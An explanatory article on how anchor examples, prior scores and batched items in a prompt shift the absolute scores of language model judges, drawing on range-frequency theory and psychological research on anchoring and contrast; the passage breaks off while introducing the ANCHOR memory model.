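# How examples in the prompt change the absolute scores of language model judges

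## What are anchor examples, and why might they change a judge's score?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a text, usually an answer that another model wrote. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name and found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agree. Developers now use judges to score benchmark answers, test applications before release, monitor them afterwards and supply training signals for other models.

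They work in two main formats. In absolute rating, which many papers call pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single answer a score on a fixed scale. A bare-bones prompt might read:

```
Score this answer from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent).
Consider accuracy and helpfulness. End with the number.

Question: Why is the sky blue?
Answer: Air scatters blue light more than red light.
```

In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers and picks the better one:

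```
Which answer is more accurate and helpful? Reply A or B.

Question: Why is the sky blue?
Answer A: Air scatters blue light more than red light.
Answer B: The sky reflects the colour of the sea.
```

Real templates are longer. The pointwise one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, asks for step-by-step reasoning before the score. The formats also serve different purposes. Pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preference data, while reward modelling and rubric-based grading need absolute scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) draws this distinction for the grading of mathematics. A student wants to know how many points a proof is worth, which a comparison with a classmate's proof doesn't show.

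The sample rating prompt contains only instructions, a question and the answer to be scored, called the target. Many prompts used in practice contain more, and the extra material can affect the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, encountered this while rating a financial advisory assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point response to the judge's prompt, the scores of other, unrelated responses shifted.

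### What can stand beside the target

An anchor example is a text placed in the judge's prompt beside the target, with or without a score. People add a scored example mainly to fix the meaning of the scale, because a score like "7 out of 10" means little without an example of a text that deserves it.

Exam boards have long given anchor examples to human scorers. *Training Packets*, a guide from the US National Center for Education Statistics, says each scorer gets a scoring guide and anchor papers, which are sample answers that illustrate the score levels. The trainer reads out the description of each level, and the group then works through the anchor papers before trying any practice sets. Essay scoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, uses calibration sets to counter "rater drift", which *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* defines as change in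 how raters interpret and use the criteria. Such examples seem to help people. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog handlers, cites research from many settings in which gold-standard examples of each level made raters more accurate.

Prompt writers have copied the idea, but they get their scores from different sources. The judge prompt in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) includes other responses to the same question with scores from human annotators, along with instructions to treat them as calibration anchors. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), a model writes three answers to match set scores (about 2 or 3, 5 or 6, and 8 or 9), with obvious differences in quality. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) have the judge model score an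 example once, then paste the result into later prompts. The scores look equally authoritative in all three cases, but only those in the first come from human raters.

A text without a score usually gives the judge facts. Most often it is a reference solution, which helps a judge that cannot reliably solve the problem itself. In a small test with ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt and 3 times out of 20 with a reference solution. A reference solution also gives the judge some information about the scale, since a judge told that a solution is correct can infer that it deserves full marks.

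A prompt can also contain a score without the text that received it. For example, in a revision loop, an answer that falls below the pass mark goes back for another attempt, and the system may carry the old score along as metadata. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this with a two-line block that gives the attempt number and a line such as "Prior score: 2.5". The old score may be left over from an earlier stage of the pipeline, without anyone having intended it as guidance.

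Finally, the prompt can contain other items that the judge must also score. Putting 25 answers into one prompt is much cheaper than sending 25 prompts, because each separate request repeats the same instructions. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study of text annotation in which batches of 25 to 100 items saved more than 80% of token costs. As the judge works through a batch, each item it scores becomes a scored example for the items that follow. When it reaches the twelfth of 25 items, it can see the other 24 texts and the scores it gave the first eleven.

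### Contrast and assimilation

Suppose a judge gives an essay 6 out of 10 when the essay is alone in the prompt, but 5 when the prompt also includes two excellent essays. This is called contrast. The score moves away from the context, so good examples lower it and poor ones raise it. Now suppose the prompt instead includes only the essay and a note that an earlier reviewer gave it a 3, and the judge again gives it a 5. This is called assimilation, because the score has moved toward the context, in this case the reviewer's 3.

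Both terms come from research on human judgment, where both effects are well documented. *Out of sight, out of mind?* (Skog, Marsh and Sörqvist, 2026) summarises a pattern in that research, in which judgments tend toward assimilation when people see the items side by side and toward contrast when they see them one after another. It also seems to matter whether people mentally group the target with its context. A prompt fits neither arrangement well, because all its texts are present at once but the model processes them in order. So the human findings supply conflicting hypotheses about LLM judges.

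They also contain a warning about method. A text and its score can push in opposite directions at the same time, as Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, showed with ratings of faces. Their analysis covers 25 students who rated 80 faces, twice each, on a scale from 1 to 8. A separate group had already rated the faces, which gave each face a value independent of the students' own ratings. The researchers then fitted, for each student,

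R<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>S<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>R<sub>t−1</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>S<sub>t−1</sub> + ε,

where R<sub>t</sub> is the student's rating of the current face, S<sub>t</sub> is the value of that face, R<sub>t−1</sub> and S<sub>t−1</sub> are the same quantities for the face before it, and ε is noise. On average β<sub>2</sub> was +0.21 and β<sub>3</sub> was −0.23 in points of the scale (+0.21 and −0.11 in standardised units). Ratings moved toward the number that the student had just given and away from the face that the student had just seen.

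The two effects nearly cancel in scale points. If the previous face was one point more attractive and was also rated one point higher, the next rating hardly changes. An experimenter who varied the face and its rating together could have seen almost no effect and wrongly concluded that context made no difference. Anyone who tests a judge with scored examples can make the same mistake, whether or not language models behave like students rating faces.

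### Why a judge is not separable by design

Much everyday use of LLM judges assumes that a score belongs to the answer alone. Xie and Alanwar turn this assumption into a definition. A judge is separable if its verdict on an item depends neither on the other items in the prompt nor on the item's position among them. Write c for the context of item i, meaning its slot, its neighbours and their order, and Y<sub>i</sub>(c) for the level that the judge assigns. Separability requires

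Y<sub>i</sub>(c) = Y<sub>i</sub>(c′)

for every item and every pair of contexts c and c′. The definition was made for batches, but it carries over to anchor examples, which are neighbours that need no verdict. A program that counts spelling mistakes essay by essay is separable.

A standard language model has no such guarantee. It processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Under what engineers call causal attention, each token can draw on the tokens before it and on none of those after it. The score comes at the end, so everything in the prompt can influence it. For a batch of k items, Xie and Alanwar write the probability of the verdicts as

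p(y | x) = ∏ p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>), with t running from 0 to k − 1.

Here x stands for all the texts, y<sub>t</sub> for the verdict on the text in slot t, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> for the verdicts the model has already written. Separability would require each factor to depend only on its own text, and nothing in the architecture enforces this.

When a model reads from left to right, the order of the prompt also matters. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69% when the passage came before the question and options. It fell to 55% when the passage came last, because the models had processed the options before the passage. Models that read in both directions, such as BERT, showed almost no gap. The task was not rating, but the mechanism should apply to judges too. If an anchor example comes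 before the target, it can affect how the model processes the target's words. If it comes after, only later tokens, including the score, can combine information from both.

A model that read in both directions could still mix a target with its neighbours, though it would be less sensitive to their order, so reading direction is not the only cause. Although nothing guarantees that a score will stay the same, it need not change, because a model could in principle learn to disregard the neighbours. Experiments are needed to show how far actual judges do so. In one case that Xie and Alanwar report, a small model failed to disregard them. It graded a student's answer correct on its own and in one random batch, but only partially correct in two others.

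An engineer can largely achieve separability by grading each item in its own prompt with no examples, but the judge must then rely on its own standard for a 7.

### When a shift is an error

Li and colleagues count any measurable shift in scores that follows a change to the scoring prompt as "scoring bias". This definition is too broad for anchor examples, because someone who adds an example of a 7 wants scores to change.

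In their own experiments, adding a reference answer with full marks changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with human ratings. Their other changes, such as reversing the order of the rubric or replacing digits with letters, each altered at most 24% of the scores. By their definition, the reference answer therefore introduced the largest bias. But it also made the scores agree better with the human ratings, so most of the shift looks like calibration.

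A better test is to swap the example for another that would serve equally well. Suppose a rubric's author would give an answer 7, but the judge gives it 9 when the prompt has no example. The author has three sample answers, each a fair illustration of a 7. The judge's score is 7.5 with the first sample in the prompt, 7 with the second, and 6.5 with the third. The author wanted the average drop of two points, but not the one-point spread. The rubric and target stayed the same, so the spread comes only from an arbitrary choice among equally good samples.

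Let s(x, e) be the score the judge gives target x with example e in the prompt, and let s* be the score the rubric's author would give. An example set calibrates the judge if the average of s(x, e) over equally suitable examples is closer to s* than the score without examples is. Both the scatter of s(x, e) around that average and any remaining distance between the average and s* are errors. The scatter is much easier to measure because it doesn't require a human to provide s*.

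The same prompt can cause both wanted and unwanted shifts in scores. Lail and Markham say they added a scored example because judges may rate the same response differently depending on what else they have seen. Their remedy relies on that same sensitivity. For each query, they drew a random example from the same category and showed it to the judge with each of four candidate answers. This made the four scores comparable, which is what matters for choosing the best answer, but scores for different queries were less comparable because the judge had seen different examples. That would be a greater concern for a developer who applied one pass mark to all queries.

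Whether a shift caused by a bare score is an error depends on where that score came from. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the prior score at random, between 0 and just under 4 on a five-point scale, and left the answer unchanged. The number therefore carried no information about quality, and any shift it caused was an error. However, they did not tell the judge that the score was random, and a real earlier score may well be informative. They note that prior scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. A judge can reasonably rely on a competent predecessor, but its score is then no longer independent, so averaging the two scores gives less reassurance than it seems to. In a batch, if the neighbouring answers are in the prompt only to save money, no one chose them to define the scale, and the shifts they cause are unwanted.

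The net effect of a scored example on an LLM judge's scores is hard to guess, because the example supplies both a text and a number. Range-frequency theory, a model of how people fit a rating scale to the items they see, predicts contrast with the example text, whereas research on anchoring mostly suggests a pull toward any number shown.

Pairwise comparison may not avoid the problem, because the judge still sees each answer next to another one, and the pairwise prompt in *From Weights to Words* (2026) also contains a low and a high example. *From Weights to Words* nevertheless recommends pairwise judging as more robust to drift in the scale, because every comparison is local. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

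When a judge's scores serve as rewards for training another model, a shift in those scores can change which answers the training reinforces if the shift depends on the answer or on which examples are in the prompt. A shift that lowers every answer's score by the same half point leaves their order intact.

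## What does range-frequency theory predict about the spread and frequency of examples?

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed range-frequency theory in the 1960s. According to the theory, a person's rating of an item depends on where it falls between the worst and best of the items they compare it with, and on how many of those items it is better than. If LLM judges work in a similar way, the quality of the best and worst anchor examples and the proportion of good examples to poor ones should both affect a target's score.

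### From a set of items to a rating

The calculation starts with the context set, which is everything the judge can compare the target with, counting the target itself. Each item has a value s, which stands for how good it seems before any rating scale comes in. The range value R locates the target between the extremes of the set:

R = (s − min) / (max − min)

An answer halfway between the worst and the best has a range value of 0.5, wherever the other answers lie. The frequency value F uses only the order of the items. With N items ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best),

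F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Both values run from 0 to 1. The judgment J is their weighted average, and the last step stretches J over the rating scale:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

rating = lowest category + J × (highest category − lowest category)

The range weight w is the share of the range value in the judgment. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* (Choplin and Wedell, 2014) uses w this way, but *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) uses it for the share of the frequency value, so anyone comparing estimates across papers has to check which one is meant. In human studies, both shares are typically about 0.5.

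The range part is easy to accept, since someone who rates essays naturally keeps the top score for the best one. The frequency part, which Parducci described as a tendency to use all the categories equally often, is less obvious. Birnbaum and Rouvere note that it can follow from an attempt to convey as much information as possible. A teacher who gives 45 of 50 essays an 8, for example, tells the students very little. Birnbaum and Rouvere also mention a more general version, in which a rater aims at some other distribution, such as fewer As than Bs and Cs.

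Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 10 with w = 0.5. The target answer has a quality of 50 on some underlying scale and is shown with five other answers.

| Context set (target in bold) | R | F | J | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, **50**, 90 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 6.85 |
| 10, **50**, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 4.15 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, **50**, 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 8.20 |

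The top two sets have the same extremes, so the target's range value is the same in both. But the target ranks above four of the other five answers in one set and only one of five in the other, so the frequency principle causes the whole drop from 6.85 to 4.15. In the bottom row, the best answer is at 60 instead of 90. The target is still second best, so its frequency value stays at 0.8. The rise from 6.85 to 8.2 therefore comes entirely from the range principle.

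All of these changes are contrast effects, but they don't shift every answer's score by the same amount. The worst answer in a set always gets a 1 and the best always gets a 10, so skew (an uneven spread, with most items near one end) affects only the answers in between. The same difference in quality also changes the rating more where answers are crowded together. In the set with 90 at the top, the ten quality points between 40 and 50 span about 1.5 rating points, whereas ten points in the empty stretch between 50 and 90 span about 0.8.

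### Exam scores, squares and numbers

*Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1983) reports the human experiment closest to a judge's task. In it, 160 undergraduates rated the performance of hypothetical students from 1 (very very bad) to 9 (very very good). Some raters saw one exam score per student and others saw two. The same forty pairs of scores appeared in two versions of the class, and 120 other students made one version mostly weak and the other mostly strong. The students who appeared in both versions got higher ratings in the weak class.

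The stretching also appeared. In the weak class, a good second exam raised the rating of a student who had done badly on the first exam more than the rating of one who had done well. In the strong class, the pattern reversed. Mellers and Birnbaum could explain both patterns by assuming that raters added their impressions of the two exams and then converted the sum into a rating as range-frequency theory describes. Someone who had studied only one class might instead have concluded that raters follow a special rule for combining two exams, such as letting a good result make up for a bad one.

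This model correlated at 0.998 with the average ratings, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers estimated the value of each exam score from the same ratings. Stronger evidence is that the values they estimated separately from the two classes were almost identical. The class seems to have changed how raters turned their impressions into numbers, but not the impressions themselves. If the same were true of an LLM judge, changing the examples would change the scores of a group of answers but not their order, as long as every answer was judged with the same examples.

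When two items are rated in different contexts, the lower one can get the higher rating. In an experiment by Birnbaum on the size of numbers, one group rated 450 higher than a separate group rated 550, because the groups had seen different sets of other numbers. The formula can produce the same kind of reversal. In the table, an answer of quality 60 gets about 5.6 in the mostly good set, which is lower than the 6.85 for an answer of quality 50 in the mostly poor set.

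In Birnbaum's more famous case, each person rated the size of a single number from 1 to 10, with no other numbers for comparison. Those who saw 9 rated it larger than others rated 221. Birnbaum argued that each number brings its own comparison set to mind, so 9 seems large for a single digit and 221 seems small for a three-digit number. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment with 444 people and traced the result to the response scale. On the original scale, the average rating was 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. When people used a slider without numbers, which the researchers converted to the same 1–10 range, the averages were 2.61 and 3.79. More than half of those who rated 9 on the numbered scale answered "9", apparently because they used the scale itself as the comparison set.

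The general idea held in two new cases, both with the slider. People rated 009 smaller than others rated 9 (1.94 against 2.43), and −2 larger than others rated 2 (2.37 against 1.58). Presumably the leading zeros led people to compare 009 with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign led them to compare −2 with negative numbers. A judge prompt without examples may not be neutral either, because the judge could score a limerick against other limericks and a legal brief against other briefs.

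In *The category effect with rating scales*, Parducci and Wedell (1986) found that skew had a smaller effect on ratings of the sizes of squares when the scale had more categories, and a larger effect when there were more different squares. The basic formula predicts neither result, since J doesn't depend on the number of categories. To fit the findings, w has to rise with the number of categories and fall with the number of stimuli.

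A likely reason is that people want to rate the same square consistently. If ten of 25 presentations show the smallest square, using five categories equally often puts five presentations in each, so that square would have to get a 1 half the time and a 2 the other half. With nine categories, each holds fewer than three presentations, and the same square would get every rating from 1 to 4. Few people would be that inconsistent, so they follow the frequency principle less closely. With more distinct squares, each appears less often and the conflict shrinks. Anchor examples in a judge prompt are usually all different and appear once each. If consistency is the right explanation, adding categories may weaken the frequency effect less for a judge than it did for people rating squares.

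### Where the rival theories disagree

Parducci's theory was meant to replace Harry Helson's simpler adaptation-level theory, in which people compare each item with a weighted average of everything relevant, including what they remember. An item equal to that average seems neutral, and the rest seem large or small relative to it. The average shifts with experience. In a 1963 study that Birnbaum and Rouvere describe, children of about ten put middle age at 36, students put it at 41, and people in their seventies put it at 49.

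Decision by sampling, proposed by Stewart, Chater and Brown in 2006, uses only the rank, which corresponds to setting w to 0 in the formula. It proposes that people draw a sample of comparable items from memory and from the situation, then count how many the target exceeds.

Most demonstrations of contrast cannot distinguish between these theories. The three sets in the table have average qualities of 40, 60 and 35, so a judge who compared the target of 50 with the average would also rate it lowest in the mostly good set and highest in the set that ends at 60. To separate the effect of rank from that of the average, an experimenter needs sets such as {10, 40, 44, 46, 50, 90} and {10, 20, 50, 54, 56, 90}, which have the same average (46.7) and the same extremes, but the target is second best in the first set and fourth best in the second.

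| Change to the context of a target of quality 50 | Range-frequency theory (w = 0.5) | Decision by sampling | Adaptation-level theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours become better than the target, extremes fixed | falls by 2.7 | falls by 5.4 | falls |
| Best neighbour drops from 90 to 60 | rises by 1.35 | no change | rises |
| Target drops from second to fourth best, same average and extremes | falls by 1.8 | falls by 3.6 | no change |

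Birnbaum and Rouvere ran tests of this kind with salaries and compared six theories, the three above and three others. In correlation–regression theory, people use the average and the standard deviation. In inferred distribution theory, they imagine a bell curve with the right average and endpoints and read the target's rank off it. In ensemble theory, they use the average and whichever endpoint is on the target's side of the average.

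In the first experiment, 325 people recruited online imagined finding a list of what 22 equally qualified colleagues earned, and rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each salary. The two lists both ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and had seven salaries in common, but the others clustered in different places. A salary of $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in one list and fourteenth in the other. People were happier with it in the list where it ranked fourteenth, even though that list had the higher average, $46,400 against $45,700. If they had compared it with the average, they should have been no happier with it there, and possibly less happy. Across the whole range, the curves of average ratings for the two lists crossed twice, near $44,000 and $48,000. Range-frequency theory and decision by sampling both predict this pattern, and the other four theories cannot produce it.

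The second experiment held rank constant and moved the endpoints. Its analysis covers 500 people, mostly students, who each saw one of four lists of 19 salaries. Thirteen salaries appeared in every list at the same ranks, while the lowest salary was $26,000 or $40,000 and the highest was $52,000 or $70,000. For $46,000, the formula with w = 0.5 predicts a rating of 4.8 in the list from $26,000 to $52,000 and 3.1 in the list from $40,000 to $70,000. Using rank alone, the predicted rating is 4 in every list. The observed ratings were highest in the list from $26,000 to $52,000 and lowest in the list from $40,000 to $70,000. They rose most steeply with salary in the narrowest list, from $40,000 to $52,000. Only range-frequency theory fits the main results of both experiments. Later versions of decision by sampling allow for range effects, but according to Birnbaum and Rouvere they don't specify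 what should happen when an experimenter moves the endpoints.

The theory predicts the pattern of ratings well but overstates the size of the differences. Average ratings in the first experiment ran from 1.6 to 5.6, while the simple formula predicts 1 to 7, and in the second experiment the gaps between lists were smaller than predicted. The main analysis of the first experiment also excludes 104 of the 325 participants, mostly because they gave every salary the same rating. It excludes 64 people for one list and 40 for the other, so random assignment gives less assurance that the two groups are comparable.

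All six theories predict contrast for a target among better or worse neighbours. The category-adjustment model, a theory of memory, predicts the opposite. Someone who remembers a value only vaguely can reduce their average error by moving their guess toward the group average. If the memory and the group average have equal weight, a remembered value of 50 becomes a guess of 45 in a group that averages 40, and 55 in a group that averages 60.

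People behaved roughly as the category-adjustment model predicts in an experiment on reproducing the lengths of lines. Choplin and Wedell tested whether memory for the calories in hamburgers also shifts toward the average. Their 743.5-calorie burger was at the 83rd percentile in one set and at the 17th in another with the same extremes. The values people recalled about a minute later depended on how crowded each part of the range was, and did not shift toward the average. The model still matters for LLM judges, because a judge with an uncertain estimate of an answer's quality could reasonably use the neighbouring answers to adjust it. This would move the estimate toward the neighbours (assimilation), even if the prompt contained no scores.

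### When instances become rare

The frequency principle also applies to yes-or-no categories. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when clearly threatening faces or unethical requests became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening and innocuous requests as unethical. Warning people about the shift or paying them to resist it didn't prevent it.

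Range-frequency theory can explain this shift, because a borderline dot ranks higher for blueness when few dots are clearly blue. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two successful replications with colours and finds that a rival account, criterion-setting theory, can also predict the size and timing of the shift. It also reports that the mix of colours changed how similar the colours looked in a task that involved no categories. This result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion from the exam experiment that context affects only how people convert impressions into ratings.

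Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found this shift when people got no feedback on their answers, and the opposite shift when they did. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) cites findings that social context affected whether the shift appeared. An LLM judge that sorts a batch of answers into "pass" and "fail" usually gets no feedback between verdicts. If it behaved like the people who got no feedback, it would fail more borderline answers as truly bad ones became rarer.

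### The context a judge already has

Many of the people excluded from the salary experiment had a good reason for their odd ratings. They were comparing the listed salaries with what they already knew about pay. Thirty-four gave every salary a 1, and some of them commented that nobody could live on so little. Fourteen gave every salary a 7, and some of them found all the amounts unbelievably high.

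Birnbaum and Rouvere estimated this prior context from the ratings of people who worked full time. Those earning less than $40,000 rated the salaries as though their comparison set ran from about $27,000 to $58,000, while for those earning $85,000 or more it ran from about $39,000 to $69,000. The exact endpoints depend on an assumed shape for the distribution, but the direction of the difference is clear enough from the raw ratings, because people with higher incomes rated the salaries lower.

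An LLM judge must have something similar, or the formula gives absurd results. If the prompt contains only the target and one slightly better example, R and F are both 0 for the target, so it gets a 1 however good it is. And if every answer in a batch improved by 20 quality points, no rating would change, because the ranks and relative distances would stay the same. Models have read many texts, including graded ones, and presumably have some idea of what a 7 looks like before they see any example.

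The salary study includes a supplementary model of how prior and present contexts might combine. It averages their cumulative distributions, which give the share of items that fall below each value. Suppose a judge has a prior context spread evenly from 0 to 100, with the same weight as the items in the prompt. The target of quality 50 then gets about 6.2 in the table's mostly poor set and 4.8 in the mostly good one, so the gap shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.35. Replacing the best answer of 90 with one of 60 no longer changes the target's score, because the extremes now come from the prior context.

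This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. If a judge's scores don't change with the range of its examples, the judge might not follow the theory, or it might follow it with a wide prior context. Researchers therefore need to vary the examples over a wide range of quality, look at the whole pattern of scores, and estimate w for each model instead of borrowing the human value.

The theory's predictions are clearest when the examples have no scores attached. A score may itself influence the judge, and it also shows where the example falls on the scale. If the highest-quality example has quality 60 and is labeled "6 out of 10", the judge can infer that better answers exist, so the example no longer marks the top of the scale.

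### Predictions for a judge prompt

The figures below use the formula with w = 0.5 and no prior context, so they are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

1. **Widen the range.** Replacing the best example with a still better one lowers the target's score, and replacing the worst with a still worse one raises it, provided the target keeps its rank. When the best example goes from 60 to 90, a target of quality 50 drops from 8.2 to 6.85 on a 1–10 scale. The example has to be replaced, because adding one changes the rank as well: with 90 as a seventh item, the score would be 6.25. A judge that used only rank would show no effect of the replacement.

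2. **Skew the examples.** With the best and worst examples fixed, mostly poor examples raise the target's score and mostly good ones lower it. In the worked example the gap is 2.7 points. It should be largest for middling targets and disappear for targets as good as the best example or as bad as the worst. The effect should remain when two sets of examples have the same average quality but give the target different ranks, which adaptation-level theory rules out.

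3. **Add categories.** The basic formula predicts that skew shifts the score by the same share of the scale whatever the number of categories. A gap of 2.7 points on a 1–10 scale corresponds to 1.2 points on a 1–5 scale and 29.7 on a 1–100 scale, or 30% of the distance from bottom to top in each case. The experiments with squares suggest that the share will be smaller on finer scales. Raw points would hide this, since they grow with the scale.

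4. **Add examples.** If the extremes and the skew stay the same, more examples should strengthen the effect of skew, as more squares did. They should also count for more against the judge's prior context. Each single addition matters less, however: one more poor answer in the mostly poor set raises the target's score by only 0.15 points. With just one example in the prompt, the theory supports a prediction about the direction of the shift but not about its size.

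## What does anchoring research predict, and where does it disagree?

In psychology, anchoring is the shift of an estimate toward a value that a person has just considered, so it is a form of assimilation. Research on anchoring deals with numbers that appear without a text, whereas range-frequency theory mainly explains what other texts might do to a target's score.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65, so a 55-point gap between two meaningless numbers produced a 20-point gap between the estimates. Paying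 participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. If an LLM judge reacted in the same proportion, raising a random earlier score by three points would raise the new score by about one.

Psychologists agree that anchoring happens but disagree about why. The explanations predict different changes beyond the shift in the estimate itself, so they have different implications for a language model judge.

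### Why a number might pull an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they are given, move away from it and stop too early. In a later version, which *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible would stop at 25% when coming up from 10 and at 45% when coming down from 65. The starting point can also be the person's own. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same product starting from 1 gave 512. The first few steps give a larger result in the descending version. (The answer is 40,320.)

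This explanation has done poorly in tests. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe an experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman in which the low anchor was a value that only 15% of an earlier group had estimated below. A new group only had to say whether the true value was higher or lower, and far more than 15% said lower, so anchoring occurred before anyone had an estimate to adjust. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the prediction that people with less time stay closer to the anchor, and four studies with 898 participants did not confirm it. In the two studies where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, anchoring disappeared. Röseler and colleagues would discard this version of the model, but they still find adjustment models of some kind the most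 promising. For a language model judge, the closest equivalent of time is probably the length of its reasoning, and these results give little reason to expect longer reasoning to weaken an anchor.

Chapman and Johnson propose that an anchor changes which features of the target come to mind. Someone who considers a low price for a bus trip might picture hard seats and diesel fumes, while someone who considers a high price might picture a luxury coach. They cite a study by Mussweiler and Strack in which people first considered whether Germany's average temperature was above or below 5°C or 20°C. The low anchor made people faster to recognise words such as "snow", and the high anchor words such as "sun". In Chapman and Johnson's own five experiments, asking people to think about how the target differs from the anchor reduced anchoring, but asking about similarities had no effect, presumably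 because people were already considering them. Anchoring was also stronger when people had first listed features of the target. However, Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Harris and others that reports failures to replicate a key result supporting this family of theories.

If a judge worked this way, a high earlier score would make it focus on an answer's strengths, so both its written critique and its score would be more favorable. Writing a detailed critique before the score could even strengthen this effect.

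In most of these experiments, the researchers asked people to compare the anchor with the quantity they would then estimate. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether an unrelated number would also affect estimates. They gave 116 students a mock quiz. Students in the anchoring groups drew a slip from a bag and always got 1,930. Some of them compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book, then estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations. Drawing the number raised this group's estimates, even though nobody had asked them to compare it with the number of countries. Wilson and colleagues call this basic anchoring. Across five studies, they found that it occurs only when people pay enough attention to the number, that knowledgeable people are less susceptible, and that a warning does little to prevent it. By analogy,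 any prominent number in a judge's prompt might influence the judge, even if the number is about something else, and an instruction to ignore it might not help.

Frederick and Mochon proposed scale distortion theory in 2012. Unlike the other theories, it explains anchoring as a change in how a person uses the scale, not in what they believe about the object. After someone has considered a small number, larger numbers on the same scale feel larger than usual. A person who thinks of a giraffe as "very heavy" therefore gives its weight as fewer kilograms if they have just estimated the weight of a raccoon. The contrast between the numbers moves the estimate toward the anchor, which is called assimilation.

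Several findings fit the scale distortion theory. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) notes that an anchor usually has no effect on a later estimate on a different scale, and that comparing the target with another object instead of a number has no effect either. But the paper's own experiment counts against the theory. 512 people compared each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, with a random length between 1 and 1,000 metres, then estimated all 13 sizes. Between each anchor and the matching estimate, they answered twelve other questions in metres, which should have overwritten any distortion. Estimates were still about 234 metres higher when the anchor was at the top of its range than when it was at the bottom. The immediately preceding estimate had a much smaller effect, about 35 metres for a difference of 1,000 metres, and this effect was not robust. Scale distortion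 therefore cannot be the main cause of ordinary anchoring, unless people remembered the anchors or treated each object as having its own scale. It remains a good explanation for how one estimate influences the next, which other theories of anchoring struggle to explain.

If anchoring works by scale distortion, an anchor should change a judge's score but not its critique. Answers scored with the same anchor should then keep their order. This is less certain if the anchor changes the judge's assessment of the answers themselves.

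Mismatched scales could help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the judge scores from 0 to 100 and the prompt says that an earlier reviewer gave the answer 9 out of 10. If the anchor works by activation, bringing the answer's strengths to mind, the score should rise. Scale distortion predicts little change, because the 9 belongs to another scale. Basic anchoring could lower the score, since 9 is a small number on the judge's scale. But a rise would not prove activation, because the judge could also reasonably convert 9 out of 10 to 90 and trust the reviewer.

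### How one context can both pull and push

The same person can show both anchoring and contrast, even though they seem like opposites. Spicer, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found both effects in perceptual tasks and knowledge questions, in two experiments with 200 adults (*Perceptual and Cognitive Judgments Show Both Anchoring and Repulsion*). Researchers have proposed several ways the two effects might combine.

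Parducci, Perrett and Marsh argued in 1969 that range and frequency can produce assimilation as well as contrast. The range part alone shows how both could happen in a judge. Suppose a judge scores answers against an expected quality range of 0 to 100 and gives a target of quality 50 a score of 5.5 out of 10. Adding an unscored example of quality 140 to the prompt widens the range and lowers the target's score to 4.2. Adding an example of quality 60 with a score of 10 can instead shrink the range, because it implies that 60 is enough for full marks. The target's score then rises to 8.5, toward the example's score. Both examples are better than the target, and the judge applies the same rule in both cases.

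Petrov and Anderson (2005), in *The Dynamics of Scaling*, explain the two directions through memory. Their model, ANCHOR, assumes that a person remembers one typical item, or anchor, for each category of the scale, such as a typical 7. The model rates a new item in three steps.

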